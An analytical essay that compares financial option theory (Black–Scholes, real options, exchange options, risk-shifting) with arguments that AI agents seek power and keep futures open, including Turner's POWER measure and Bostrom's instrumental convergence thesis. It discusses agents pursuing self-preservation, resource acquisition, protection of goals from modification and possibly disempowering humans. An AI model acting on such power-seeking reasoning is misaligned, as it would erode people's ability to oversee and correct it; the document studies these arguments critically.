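# What financial option theory does and does not carry over to agents' futures

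## Options and agents: the background

In finance, an option is a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. Economists have had a workable formula for valuing options since 1973, and they soon saw the same structure in decisions that involve no contract. Krainer (1998), in *The 1997 Nobel Prize in Economics*, describes a firm that would lose money by building a factory today but might profit from building it later if demand picks up. That firm in effect holds an option on the factory, which economists call a "real option". Robert Merton, who shared the 1997 prize, made the point more broadly when he said in a lecture reported by MIT News that "options are everywhere". His examples ranged from drug research to film sequels.

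Some writers on artificial intelligence reason similarly about agents. An agent that can still reach many different futures seems to hold many options. Options are valuable, so agents with quite different goals would all have reason to keep futures open and to gather the power that keeps them open. If keeping futures open is like holding options, half a century of results about volatility, waiting and early exercise might apply to agents. Which results apply depends on their assumptions about the thing held, and several of those assumptions concern markets, which may have nothing to do with an agent's future.

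### One contract

Take an asset that trades at 100 today. A *call* on it with a strike of 100 and a year to run gives the holder the right to buy the asset for 100. The asset is the *underlying*, the thing whose value decides what the option pays, and the *strike* is the fixed price at which the holder may buy. If the asset stands at 130 when the year is up, the holder buys at 100 and is 30 ahead. If it stands at 70, the holder walks away. A *put* is the right to sell at the strike, so a put on the same terms pays 30 in the second case and nothing in the first. Writing $S_T$ for the asset's price at the end and $K$ for the strike:

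$$\text{call pays } \max(S_T-K,\,0), \qquad \text{put pays } \max(K-S_T,\,0).$$

The holder pays the seller, called the *writer*, a nonrefundable *premium* up front for the right. Suppose the premium on the call is 10.45. The holder then comes out ahead only if the asset finishes above 110.45 (ignoring interest on the premium), and can never lose more than 10.45. The writer keeps the 10.45 whatever happens, but must sell the asset for 100 if the holder asks, even if its price has risen to 300.

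*Exercising* an option means using it, which ends it. *Expiry* is the date after which nobody can use it. The holder can exercise an American option at any time up to expiry, but a European option only on one specified date. The names have nothing to do with where the contracts trade.

The Options Industry Council's *Options Overview for Investors* splits the premium into two parts. Intrinsic value is what the holder would gain by exercising immediately, and *time value* is the rest. On the first day, exercising the 100-strike call would mean paying 100 for something worth 100, so the call has no intrinsic value and the whole 10.45 is time value.

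The SEC's *An Introduction to Options*, a beginners' bulletin from staff at the US securities regulator, gives an example that shows both the exercise value and the time value of a call. An investor pays \$2.20 a share for a call with a strike of \$70 while the stock is at \$68. Two weeks later the stock is at \$80 and the call trades at \$10.20. Exercising would bring \$10 a share, so the other \$0.20 is time value, which an investor who exercises loses. Selling the call brings in the full \$10.20 a share, or \$1,020 on the usual contract of 100 shares, for a profit of \$800. If the investor holds the call instead, in the bulletin's example the stock falls to \$65 by expiry and the whole \$220 premium is lost.

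The holder of a listed option can use it, sell it or wait. An agent with an open future usually cannot sell it and can only use it or wait.

### What goes into the price

Options Clearing Corporation (2021), a set of training slides from the clearing house for US listed options, gives the inputs to a pricing model as the stock price, the strike, volatility, the time to expiry and the cost of money, meaning interest less dividends. *Volatility* is how widely the underlying's value is expected to vary per unit of time. Delany, in *Options pricing*, counts interest and dividends separately, which makes six inputs, and credits the list to Fischer Black and Myron Scholes. That is slightly off. Black and Scholes (1973), in *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities*, assumed a stock that pays no dividends, and the adjustment for payouts came afterwards. Their formula for a European call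 is

$$C = S\,N(d_1) - K e^{-rT} N(d_2),$$

$$d_1 = \frac{\ln(S/K) + (r+\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2)\,T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}, \qquad d_2 = d_1 - \sigma\sqrt{T},$$

where $S$ is today's price, $T$ the years left, $r$ the interest rate, $\sigma$ the volatility, and $N(d)$ the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $d$. Put in $S=K=100$, one year, 5% interest and 20% volatility. Then $d_1=0.35$ and $d_2=0.15$, and the formula gives $63.68-53.23=10.45$, the premium of the call above. The matching put comes to 5.57.

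A call is worth more when the asset price is higher and less when the strike is higher. Interest raises its value because the holder pays the strike later, and 100 due in a year costs only 95.12 today. Payouts such as dividends lower its value because they go to whoever owns the share, and the holder of a call doesn't own it yet. More time and more volatility both raise the value of this call.

Surprisingly, as Black and Scholes point out, the formula does not include the stock's expected return. Someone who expects the stock to double and someone who expects it to halve should put the same price on the call if they agree about today's stock price, the interest rate and the volatility. This works because a trader can copy the option's payoff by trading the stock and borrowing (*replication*), so any other price would let someone make a riskless profit. The omission of expected return is a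 reason to be cautious about applying the formula to agents, because how good an agent expects its futures to be seems central to their value, and there is no obvious reason for it to drop out.

### An agent, described simply

For present purposes an agent is anything that chooses actions so as to reach outcomes that rank high by some goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use the standard toy version, a Markov decision process. The world is always in one of finitely many states. In each state the agent picks an action, and the action leads, perhaps with some chance involved, to the next state. The goal is a reward function $R$, which attaches a number to every state. Later rewards count for less: a reward $t$ steps away gets the weight $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A path through states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ is therefore worth

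$$R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \cdots$$

Discounting by $\gamma$ has much the same effect as interest in the option formula. At 5% interest, a one-year step corresponds to $\gamma \approx 0.951$.

In the running example, an agent can go left into one room, go right into another, or shut down. All three moves are irreversible. Past its doorway, the right-hand room has two places, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The left-hand room is similar, except that the agent cannot stay in one of its two places. Shutdown is a *terminal state*, which leads only to itself. The first move therefore shrinks the set of outcomes the agent can reach.

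Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, supplies a goal for this agent: a reward of 3 per step for being shut down, 2 for either place in the left room, 1 for either place in the right room, and 0 at the start and in the doorways. With $\gamma=0.9$, shutting down is worth 27, going left 16.2 and going right 8.1. This agent shuts itself down and closes off everything else, quite rationally. Now swap the 3 with one of the 1s on the right. Going right is worth 24.3, going left still 16.2, and shutting down 9. The map of reachable states is exactly the same in both cases, and only the goal has moved. (Turner and colleagues average over many such goals to get a measure of a state, which they call POWER.)

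*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) instead uses finite decision trees, in which choices and chance events lead to a final outcome. Only that outcome has a utility, a number for how well it serves the agent's goal. A tree looks more like a European option, with its single payoff at the end, while the Markov version looks more like an asset that pays something every period, though I would not make much of this difference.

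The word "option" also has a technical meaning in reinforcement learning, unrelated to the financial one, where it refers to a packaged action that runs over several steps.

### Instrumental convergence

The claim that agents with different goals would want some of the same things goes back to Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), written for a 2008 conference. The paper argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Such systems would try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification and themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. The argument about resources is the simplest. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), published on Omohundro's own site, states that most goals need physical and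 computational resources, and that having more of them usually allows a better outcome. This applies even to a robot whose only goal is to win at chess.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name and wording. The *instrumental convergence* thesis holds that attaining certain things would raise the chance that an agent's goal is realized, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because people wouldn't use it for things like filing tax returns, which they do to avoid trouble.

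Bostrom discusses five such intermediate goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. Neither this list nor the drives in Omohundro's abstract include keeping options open, although one could argue that it lies behind several of them. Tarsney includes it among the goals that people have since proposed, and Turner and colleagues make it central. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, the best policy under most reward functions heads for the states that leave more options open. They define "most" by counting the ways of shuffling rewards among states.

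Thorstad notices two claims in Bostrom's sentence. The first is that certain things would help with many goals, and the second is that agents will pursue them. The second doesn't follow from the first, because agents have more than one goal. Money would help with many of Thorstad's aims, but Thorstad would not rob a bank for it even if sure of getting away. If option theory carries over, it bears on the first claim. A premium measures what a right is worth, and it takes a further assumption to predict what the holder will do, let alone to conclude that an agent will take control from humans. Thorstad also cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humans might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

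### The two vocabularies

| Option contract | Nearest thing for an agent | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying: a traded asset | How well the reachable outcomes serve the goal | Loose. Two agents in the same state can have different "underlyings" |
| Strike: a fixed sum, due on exercise | The cost of taking the step, including whatever it closes off | Loose. Nothing fixes the cost in advance |
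| Expiry: a date in the contract | The moment an outcome stops being reachable | Partial. The agent may not know when that is |
| Premium: a payment to the writer | Whatever the agent gives up to keep an outcome reachable | Partial. Often nobody receives it |
| Exercise: ends the option | An irreversible step | Fairly good, though the step may open new choices |
| Interest rate: set by the market | The agent's discounting | Good in form, but it belongs to the agent |
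| Payouts: dividends the holder misses | Reward the agent misses while it waits | Fairly good |
| Volatility of the underlying | Uncertainty about outcomes, or perhaps about the goal | Unclear |
| Writer: owes performance | **No obvious counterpart** | |
| Market price of the option | **No obvious counterpart** | |

When the holder of a listed option exercises it, the clearing system assigns the exercise to a writer, who is obliged to deliver. In the two-room example, nobody is obliged to provide the agent with a door. The rules of the toy world guarantee the door, but an agent outside a toy world has no such guarantee. The agent in the example also can't look up what its access to the right-hand room is worth, or sell that access and go left with the proceeds.

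The strike is also a somewhat doubtful match, even though it has an entry. In the contract, the strike stays at 100 however far the asset's price moves, and the holder's whole gain comes from the difference between the two. When the agent at the starting point chooses one future, it mainly gives up the others. Under Thorstad's first goal, going left means giving up a shutdown worth 27, and after the swap it means giving up a right-hand room worth 24.3. The "strike" therefore changes with the same goal that sets the value of the "underlying". Options to exchange one risky asset for another also work this way, so the comparison with finance still holds, but it doesn't fit the plain call with a fixed strike that most people have in mind when they talk about keeping their options open.

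## The formula both share: the expected best of several alternatives

Whether the strike is fixed or moves, the holder of a call decides after seeing what the asset is worth, and takes the larger of zero and $S_T-K$, the gain or loss from buying at the strike. An agent does the same with more alternatives when it picks among reachable futures after learning which of them suits its goal.

### Choosing late

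Suppose the asset will end the year at 130 or 70, with equal chances, and the strike is 100. Someone who had to commit today could promise to buy, which brings 30 half the time and −30 the other half, or promise not to buy. Both promises are worth zero on average. The holder of the call waits, collects 30 in the good case and nothing in the bad one, and averages 15. For any alternatives with uncertain values $V_1,\dots,V_n$,

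$$E[\max(V_1,\dots,V_n)] \;\ge\; \max(E[V_1],\dots,E[V_n]).$$

The inequality holds because the best value in every outcome is at least as high as each alternative's value, so the average of the best value is at least as high as each alternative's average. The left side is what someone gets on average by choosing after the values are known, and the right side is what they get on average by choosing now and sticking to it. *Flexibility value* is the left side minus the right.

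Flexibility is valuable only if new information could change the choice and arrives before the holder has to choose. If the asset were going to end at 130 or 110, the holder would buy either way, so choosing late would add nothing despite the uncertainty.

The one-year call worth 10.45 splits up in the same way. A binding agreement to buy the asset for 100 in a year is worth $100-95.12=4.88$ today. The call is worth 5.57 more, which is exactly the price of the matching put, because the right to back out of a purchase at 100 protects the buyer just as a right to sell at 100 would. The flexibility value of 5.57 is therefore smaller than the call's time value of 10.45, which also includes 4.88 of interest on the strike the holder has not yet paid. These are market prices, not averages over anyone's own probabilities, but the algebra is the same.

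### Kreps's menus

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, derived the formula from people's choices between *menus*, sets of items from which the person will later pick one. In the standard theory, a menu is exactly as good as its best item, so merging two menus is no improvement on the better of the two. Kreps allowed the merged menu to be strictly better than either, and required that a menu be at least as good as every smaller menu inside it. He also required that if adding $B$ to menu $A$ makes no difference, adding $B$ still makes no difference once $A$ has grown. *Closure operators* (2022), a mathematical paper on choice and classification, calls these two conditions "desire for flexibility" and "ordinal submodularity".

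Anyone who ranks menus in this way acts as if uncertain about their own future tastes. In the form in which the economist Sadowski restates the theorem, the worth of a menu is

$$V(A)=\sum_{s}\pi(s)\,\max_{x\in A}u_s(x),$$

where $s$ runs over possible tastes, $\pi(s)$ is the weight on each, and $u_s(x)$ is how good item $x$ would be under taste $s$. Say that tomorrow is equally likely to be cold or hot. Soup is worth 10 on a cold day and 2 on a hot one, and salad is worth 3 and 9. Either dish ordered in advance is worth 6 on average. The menu with both is worth $\tfrac12(10)+\tfrac12(9)=9.5$, so its flexibility value is 3.5.

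An item that a person would not choose under any taste they might have adds nothing to this sum. Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, gives an example of why that might be troubling. Ann is so loyal to her government that she would never criticize it, which means that under this formula she loses nothing if the government takes away her right to do so. Sher responds by adding a separate term for the intrinsic value of freedom. Option theory has no such term, and under it a contract that nobody will ever exercise is worth nothing.

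Choices among menus don't reveal the probability-like weights $\pi(s)$, because halving the weight on a taste and doubling all its utilities leaves the value of every menu unchanged. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, let people choose among a richer set of menus and so got uniqueness results that Kreps could not. *Neutral freedom and freedom as control* points out that even then, many probability measures fit the same preferences until one fixes a scale for the utilities.

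Kreps's formula contains a call in a rather literal sense. Let $M_A$ be the value of the best item already on the menu, which varies with taste. Adding $x$ then raises the menu's worth by

$$E[\max(u(x)-M_A,\;0)].$$

This is the payoff of a call on $x$ whose strike is the value of the best thing the holder could have had anyway. A bigger menu raises the strike, so adding the same item to it is worth less. In Sher's example, the chance to see a particular film is worth less to someone who already has many films to choose from than to someone who has none.

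### How POWER is built

Turner and colleagues define their measure of a state in a few steps. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. Starting from state $s$, each policy leads to a discounted count of the time spent in each state, which they call a visit distribution, $\mathbf f$. Multiply each state's count by its reward, add up, and the result is the policy's value, $\mathbf f^\top \mathbf r$. The agent takes the policy with the highest value:

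$$V^*_R(s,\gamma)=\max_{\mathbf f\in\mathcal F(s)}\mathbf f^\top\mathbf r,$$

where $\mathcal F(s)$ contains all the visit distributions available from $s$. For a single known goal, as Thorstad explains, the first-pass measure of power is just this number. For many possible goals, it is the average of $V^*_R$ over reward functions drawn from some distribution $\mathcal D$.

That average is Kreps's formula with different labels. The menu is $\mathcal F(s)$, each item on it is a whole course of action, and reward functions play the part of tastes. Two flaws then need fixing. The average includes the reward for being in $s$ to begin with, which the agent can't affect, and it tends to grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues subtract the first and rescale to deal with the second:

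$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average reward per step, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

Kreps infers the weights from a person's choices, whereas here an analyst picks $\mathcal D$, and the ranking of states can depend on which $\mathcal D$ the analyst picks. The uncertainty may also be the analyst's alone, since the agent may know its goal.

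Economists had come close to this measure from another direction. Sher reports that Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1995 to use a model like Kreps's as a model of freedom. *Neutral freedom and freedom as control* adds the requirement that whoever judges the menus treat all outcomes alike in advance, and derives the expected best item under tastes that are symmetric across outcomes. This is nearly POWER with interchangeable rewards, except that the person makes one choice from a menu instead of following a policy over many steps. (With decision trees, Tarsney also defines power in a closely parallel way.)

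### One, two and three end states

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is close enough to 1 that only the state where the agent ends up matters. The best of $n$ draws falls below $x$ with probability $x^n$, so its average is $n/(n+1)$.

| Reachable end states | Expected best | Flexibility value | Gain from the last one added |
|---|---|---|---|
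| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| 10 | 10/11 | 9/22 | 1/110 |

The second end state adds 1/6 and the third only half as much, because the third helps only if it beats the better of the first two. By the tenth, there is hardly anything left to gain.

These numbers assume that the rewards are independent. A second end state adds nothing if its reward always equals the first one's. But if its reward is 1 minus the first one's, so that it is high exactly when the first is low, the expected best rises to 3/4, as much as it would from adding two independent end states. The number of reachable futures is therefore a poor guide to their combined value.

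Diminishing returns also apply to outcomes, but not necessarily to the means of reaching them. A key or a locked door alone adds no new outcome, but the two together might open up a whole room. An agent collecting tools could therefore see increasing returns for quite a while, even though each new outcome adds less value the more outcomes the agent already has.

In the two-room example, Turner and colleagues calculate POWER under the same uniform rewards. The shutdown state has POWER 1/2, because the agent gets only one draw. A place in the right-hand room has POWER 2/3, because the agent can settle in the better of two places. It could also alternate between them forever, but no reward function makes that strictly better than settling, so this option does not increase POWER.

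The left-hand room comes out in between. From the place where the agent can stay, POWER is

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac23+\frac12\gamma\right),$$

or about 0.59 at $\gamma=0.9$. On every other step the agent can be in whichever place is better, which averages 2/3. On the steps between, it is back in the first place whatever its goal, and that averages 1/2.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives general limits on POWER when rewards are independent and identically distributed. A state's POWER is at least the average of one draw and at most the expected best of as many draws as there are states. The example has eight states, so no state's POWER could exceed 8/9. At a discount rate below 1, a state could reach that limit only if the agent could move from it to any state with certainty in one step and then stay there.

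### Control and luck

POWER can be high when *flexibility value* is low, because POWER is a level and flexibility value is a gap. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a paper on how an AI adviser might erode human control, objects that POWER does not distinguish control from luck. A state that brings high reward whatever the agent does has high POWER, even though the agent controls nothing there.

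The objection is correct, but it does not change how the numbers above rank the states. With independent, identically distributed rewards, every policy has the same expected reward per step, 1/2, so subtracting the value of the best fixed choice lowers every state's number by 1/2. The objection matters when $\mathcal D$ gives some states a higher expected reward than others. If the shutdown state always has reward 1 and every other state has reward 0, shutdown has the highest possible POWER but a flexibility value of zero. Flexibility value seems the better measure for a comparison with options, since it isolates what the right to choose adds.

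A state's high POWER also doesn't mean that an agent should go there. In one of Turner and colleagues' small environments, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with POWER 2/3, yet north-east is the best move with probability 2/3. Going north-east keeps available only two of the three end states that can be reached by going north. But if the agent's favorite is one of those two, going north is a detour, and since the agent already knows its goal, it gains nothing from delaying the choice.

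### When an extra alternative can hurt

One result carries over from options to agents with no further assumption about markets, probabilities or likely goals. If a lone agent chooses well, an extra alternative either raises the value it can attain or leaves that value unchanged, provided that adding the alternative uses no resources and doesn't alter the others. This holds for every goal, because the best of the longer list is at least as good as the best of the shorter one. The agent has to be alone because others might react to what it can now do.

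The condition "costs nothing" excludes delay, among other things. Turner proves that if an agent doesn't discount and can reach state B from state A with certainty, then A has at least as much POWER as B. With discounting, A can have less. For example, if a corridor of three forced steps leads to the right-hand room, then at $\gamma=0.9$ POWER is about 0.62 at the start of the corridor and 0.67 inside the room. Certainty is needed even without discounting. If every action leads to a high-POWER state or a low-POWER state with equal probability, the starting state's POWER is halfway between theirs, and so lower than that of the high-POWER state it might reach.

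Upkeep is the more familiar cost. If each end state in the table after the first costs 0.1 to keep reachable, two are worth $0.667-0.1=0.567$ and three are worth $0.75-0.2=0.55$, so the agent should let the third one go. Because each additional end state adds less than the one before, even a small constant cost eventually outweighs the gain. Examining alternatives can also be costly. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026), a decision theory paper, models a person who can scrutinize a menu at a cost. It proves that, within its model, a person always weakly prefers larger menus exactly when their choices fit a version in which scrutiny has no cost.

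The formula also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes in choosing. Turner and colleagues describe a world with an astronomical number of actions. In the left-hand state, half the actions lead to one end state and half to another. In the right-hand state, one action leads to a third end state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. With uniform rewards and no discounting, a perfect agent has POWER 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two rare ones, so for practical purposes it has 2/3 on the left and 1/2 on the right. Turner and colleagues compare this to a lottery, where a player following some policy would buy the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that the player has the power to win.

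An alternative that an agent can't find is useless to it, but one it misjudges can leave it worse off. Suppose an agent has something worth 0.6 for certain and gains access to an alternative worth 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. If it can always tell whether the alternative is worth 1 or 0, its expected value rises to 0.64. If it mistakes a worthless alternative for a good one a fifth of the time, its expected value falls to 0.53, less than the 0.6 it would have had without the extra choice.

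Someone who foresees such mistakes may reasonably want a smaller menu, like people who keep no cigarettes in the house. Dekel and colleagues extend Kreps's model to allow this preference for commitment. *Closure operators* proves that a sum-of-best-items formula can represent any ranking of menus if some tastes may count negatively. With three items, 14 tastes are always enough. The formula therefore supports keeping alternatives open only if every taste counts positively, meaning that the agent trusts its later self to choose well.

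## Why volatility raises an option's value, and when it does not

Being able to choose later is worth more when the possible outcomes are further apart. Take a call option with a strike price of 100 on an asset that will end the year at either 120 or 80, with even odds. It pays 20 or nothing, so its expected payoff is 10. Now suppose the asset will end at 140 or 60. Its average is still 100, but the call pays 40 or nothing, so its expected payoff is 20. The wider spread raises the good outcome by 20 and lowers the bad one by 20, but the holder loses nothing from the lower outcome because the call already paid nothing at 80.

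### Jensen's inequality

The call has a *convex payoff*, one that gains more from a rise than it loses from an equal fall. For any convex function $f$, Jensen's inequality holds:

$$E[f(X)] \;\ge\; f(E[X]).$$

For the asset worth either 120 or 80, the left side is 10. The right side is the call's payoff at the average price of 100, which is zero.

Suppose that $Y$ is $X$ plus some noise $Z$, and that $Z$ averages zero whatever value $X$ takes. Because $f$ is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that when $X=x$, the average of $f(x+Z)$ is at least $f(x)$. Averaging over every $x$ gives $E[f(Y)]\ge E[f(X)]$. The 140-or-60 asset has this form, with $X$ equal to 120 or 80. From 120, the value moves to 140 with probability 3/4 or to 60 with probability 1/4, which leaves the average at 120. From 80, the two probabilities are swapped, which leaves the average at 80.

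Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, proved that three definitions of $Y$ being riskier than $X$ are equivalent: $Y$ has the distribution of $X$ plus noise, every risk-averse person prefers $X$ to $Y$, and $Y$ can be obtained from $X$ by a series of *mean-preserving spreads*, which move probability from the center toward both tails without changing the mean. Higher variance is not equivalent to any of these. Their proof uses the function $\max(y-x,0)$, which is the payoff of a put with strike $y$. So if two assets have the same mean, one is riskier in this sense exactly when the expected payoff of a put on it is at least as high at every strike. The same is true of calls, since a call's payoff minus a put's is the asset's price minus the strike.

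In the Black–Scholes formula, the one-year call that costs 10.45 at 20% volatility costs 6.80 at 10% and 18.02 at 40%. With no volatility it would cost 4.88, the interest on the strike.

The argument also covers an agent that picks the best of several futures, because the maximum of several numbers is a convex function of them. Adding noise to the futures' values can therefore raise the expected value of the best one but cannot lower it, provided that the noise averages zero whatever the values were before it was added and that the agent sees the resulting values before it chooses. Whether an agent's doubt about its own goal counts as this kind of noise is a separate question.

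Volatility raises an option's value only if the holder can see the result in time to act on it. Rasmusen (2020), in *Why Firms Reduce Business Risk Revisited*, separates risk about a policy's average profitability from noise in its cash flows. Risk about average profitability is good for a firm because the firm can abandon a policy that turns out badly. Noise makes it harder to tell which policies those are.

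### Extra risk that adds nothing

Increasing risk through a mean-preserving spread never lowers an option's value but may leave it unchanged. Rasmusen (2007), in *When Does Extra Risk Strictly Increase an Option's Value*, points out that this theorem, which goes back to Robert Merton, is weaker than the claim, often made in textbooks, that more risk makes an option more valuable. If a stock stands at 40 and a call's strike is 50, moving probability among prices below 50 does not change the call's value. Similarly, extra uncertainty adds no value for an agent that would choose the same future anyway.

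A call on the asset with higher variance is not always worth more, even when the two assets have the same mean. In one of Rasmusen's examples, two assets both have a mean of 8. The first ends at 7 with probability 0.8 or at 12 with probability 0.2, so its variance is 4. The second ends at 0 with probability 0.2 or at 10 with probability 0.8, so its variance is 16. A call with a strike of 11 has an expected payoff of 0.2 on the first asset and zero on the second.

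A single spread moves probability from one point to a lower point and a higher one. It raises an option's value exactly when the strike lies between those two outer points. An option gains value at every strike if the new distribution has less probability than the old one at each point in the middle and more at each point on both sides. Rasmusen calls such a distribution "pointwise riskier".

The paper also proposed, wrongly, that a riskier distribution raises the value of every option if it puts more weight on both extremes. Suppose an asset is equally likely to end at 70, 80, 90, 110, 120 or 130. Now move the probability at 80 equally to 70 and 90, and the probability at 120 equally to 110 and 130. Both extremes become more likely, but a call with a strike of 100 has an expected payoff of 10 before and after, because no probability has crossed 100. Rasmusen later posted a notice that a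 number of the paper's results are false, crediting James Huang and Deyuan Zhang, whose *Some new results on when extra risk strictly increases an option's value* (2013) gives a necessary and sufficient condition.

### What has to stay fixed

The expected payoffs above are not market prices. Merton (1973) showed in *Theory of Rational Option Pricing* that a call's price never falls as its stock becomes riskier. But Jagannathan (1984) objected in *Call Options and the Risk of Underlying Securities* that the proof needs restrictive assumptions about how markets price payoffs, and gave a counterexample.

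A call on a riskier stock can cost less than a call on a safer stock with the same price. Suppose the economy has four equally likely states, two bad and two good. Investors pay 0.35 today for a unit of money in either bad state and 0.15 for a unit in either good one. Stock A pays 110 in one bad state, 90 in the other and 100 in both good states. Stock B pays 100 in both bad states, 120 in one good state and 80 in the other. Both stocks cost 100 today, and B is riskier. But a call with a strike of 100 costs $0.35\times10=3.5$ on A and $0.15\times20=3$ on B, because the call on B pays only in a good state, when investors value extra money less.

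An agent that averages its rewards avoids this problem because a unit of reward counts the same in every state. For markets, *General Properties of Option Prices* (Bergman, Grundy and Wiener, 1996) shows that higher volatility never lowers the value of a claim with a convex payoff at expiry, provided that the price moves without jumps and its volatility at any moment depends only on the current price and the date. If the volatility is unknown but sure to stay between 20% and 40%, the call above must be worth between 10.45 and 18.02.

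The comparisons so far are between assets with the same value today. Berg, Mölls and Willershausen (2009), in *(Real-)Options, Uncertainty and Comparative Statics*, argue that this is often the wrong comparison for a real option, whose underlying asset is the present value of a project's cash flows. If the project becomes riskier in a way that investors can't diversify away, they demand a higher return, and the present value falls.

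Higher volatility can lower an option's value if it also raises the return investors demand. Suppose a firm can start a project at any time for 100. The project would bring in 8 in its first year, growing 3% a year, and investors demand an annual return of 5% plus 0.3 percentage points for each point of volatility. At 20% volatility they demand 11%, so the project is worth $8/(0.11-0.03)=100$. By the standard formula for an option that never expires, the right to start it is worth about 13. At 40% volatility investors demand 17%, so the project is worth 57 and the right to start it about 5. If the project's value and payout rate had stayed the same, the right's value would have risen to about 31.

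Greater uncertainty does not always make an agent's option more valuable either, even when no investors are involved. A storm makes a voyage less predictable, but it also makes the voyage worse on average, and being able to turn back may not make up for that loss.

### The better of two assets

An agent that gives up one future to take another holds something closer to an exchange option than to a plain call. Margrabe, in *The Value of an Option to Exchange One Asset for Another*, derived the price of a right to hand over asset 2 and receive asset 1. It is a call on one asset and a put on the other at once. Owning asset 2 together with this right amounts to owning the better of the two:

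$$\max(S_1,S_2)=S_2+\max(S_1-S_2,\,0).$$

With no payouts from either asset, the right is worth

$$S_1N(d_1)-S_2N(d_2),\qquad d_1=\frac{\ln(S_1/S_2)+\tfrac12\sigma^2T}{\sigma\sqrt T},\qquad d_2=d_1-\sigma\sqrt T,$$

$$\sigma^2=\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

This is the Black–Scholes formula with the second asset in place of the strike and no interest rate. Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two assets' returns, and $\sigma$ measures how far the assets drift apart. For two assets that both stand at 100, have 20% volatility and leave a year to choose:

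| Correlation | Combined volatility σ | Value of the right to swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 8.9% | 3.57 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 7.97 |
| 0 | 28.3% | 11.25 |
| −1 | 40% | 15.85 |

Each asset is equally volatile in every row. If they always move together, the right to swap is worthless however wildly they move.

Making one of the assets more volatile can lower the value of choosing between them. If asset 2 has 40% volatility and a correlation of 0.9 with asset 1, raising asset 1's volatility from 10% to 20% lowers $\sigma$ from 31% to 24% and the value of the right to swap from 12.4 to 9.4, because asset 1's moves become closer in size to asset 2's.

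Suppose the value of each of several futures is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of two independent futures averages 105.6, and the best of ten averages 115.4. If every pair of the ten has a correlation of 0.9, the best averages only 104.9, so ten highly correlated futures are worth less than two independent ones. An agent with ten plans that all depend on the same power station may be in this position.

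*Options on the minimum or the maximum of two risky assets* (Stulz, 1982) covers the worse of two assets as well as the better. The two always add up to $S_1+S_2$, so divergence lowers the value of the worse by as much as it raises the value of the better. In the table's example, a claim to the worse asset is worth 100 at a correlation of 1 and 88.75 at a correlation of 0. An agent that needs fuel and spare parts in fixed proportion is limited by the scarcer one, so it would prefer the two to move together.

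Exercising an exchange option can also give the holder the right to make another exchange. Carr (1988), in *The Valuation of Sequential Exchange Opportunities*, derives a formula for such compound options, which look more like an agent's position when one step opens the next choice.

### A floor on losses

Shareholders in an indebted firm hold a call on its assets, with the debt as the strike. If the assets are worth $V$ when a debt of $D$ falls due, the shareholders can pay the debt and keep the rest, or default and leave the assets to the lenders, so their stake pays $\max(V-D,0)$. Merton worked out this view of equity in 1974. Two years later, Michael Jensen and William Meckling drew attention to how this can give shareholders who control the firm an incentive to take risks at the lenders' expense.

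Suppose the firm owes 90. A safe project leaves assets of 100 for certain, so shareholders get 10 and lenders get 90. A gamble leaves 150 or 30 with even odds, an average of 90. Shareholders get 60 or nothing, 30 on average, and lenders get 90 or 30, 60 on average. The gamble lowers the average total by 10, but shareholders gain 20 on average because lenders lose 30.

How much shareholders gain from volatility depends on how close the firm's assets are in value to its debt. With assets of 100, debt of 100 due in a year and interest at 5%, doubling volatility from 20% to 40% raises the value of the equity by 7.57. With debt of 30, the same change raises it by less than 0.01. When Berg and colleagues let the value of the firm's assets fall as risk rises in Merton's model, more uncertainty always lowers the value of equity for firms with a credit rating of BB or better.

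Managers can face a similar incentive. *Managerial Risk-Shifting Incentives of Option-Based Compensation* (Hjortshøj, 2007) finds evidence that managers with option-based pay raise both the riskiness of their firms' assets and the amount of debt. Bergman and colleagues describe managers who lose their jobs if the stock ends below a target and earn a bonus if it ends above. Managers who are behind near the deadline switch to high-variance projects because nothing else can save their jobs, while those who are ahead lock in the bonus. A call with a high enough strike can then be worth more when the stock is low than when it is high, which never happens in the Black–Scholes model.

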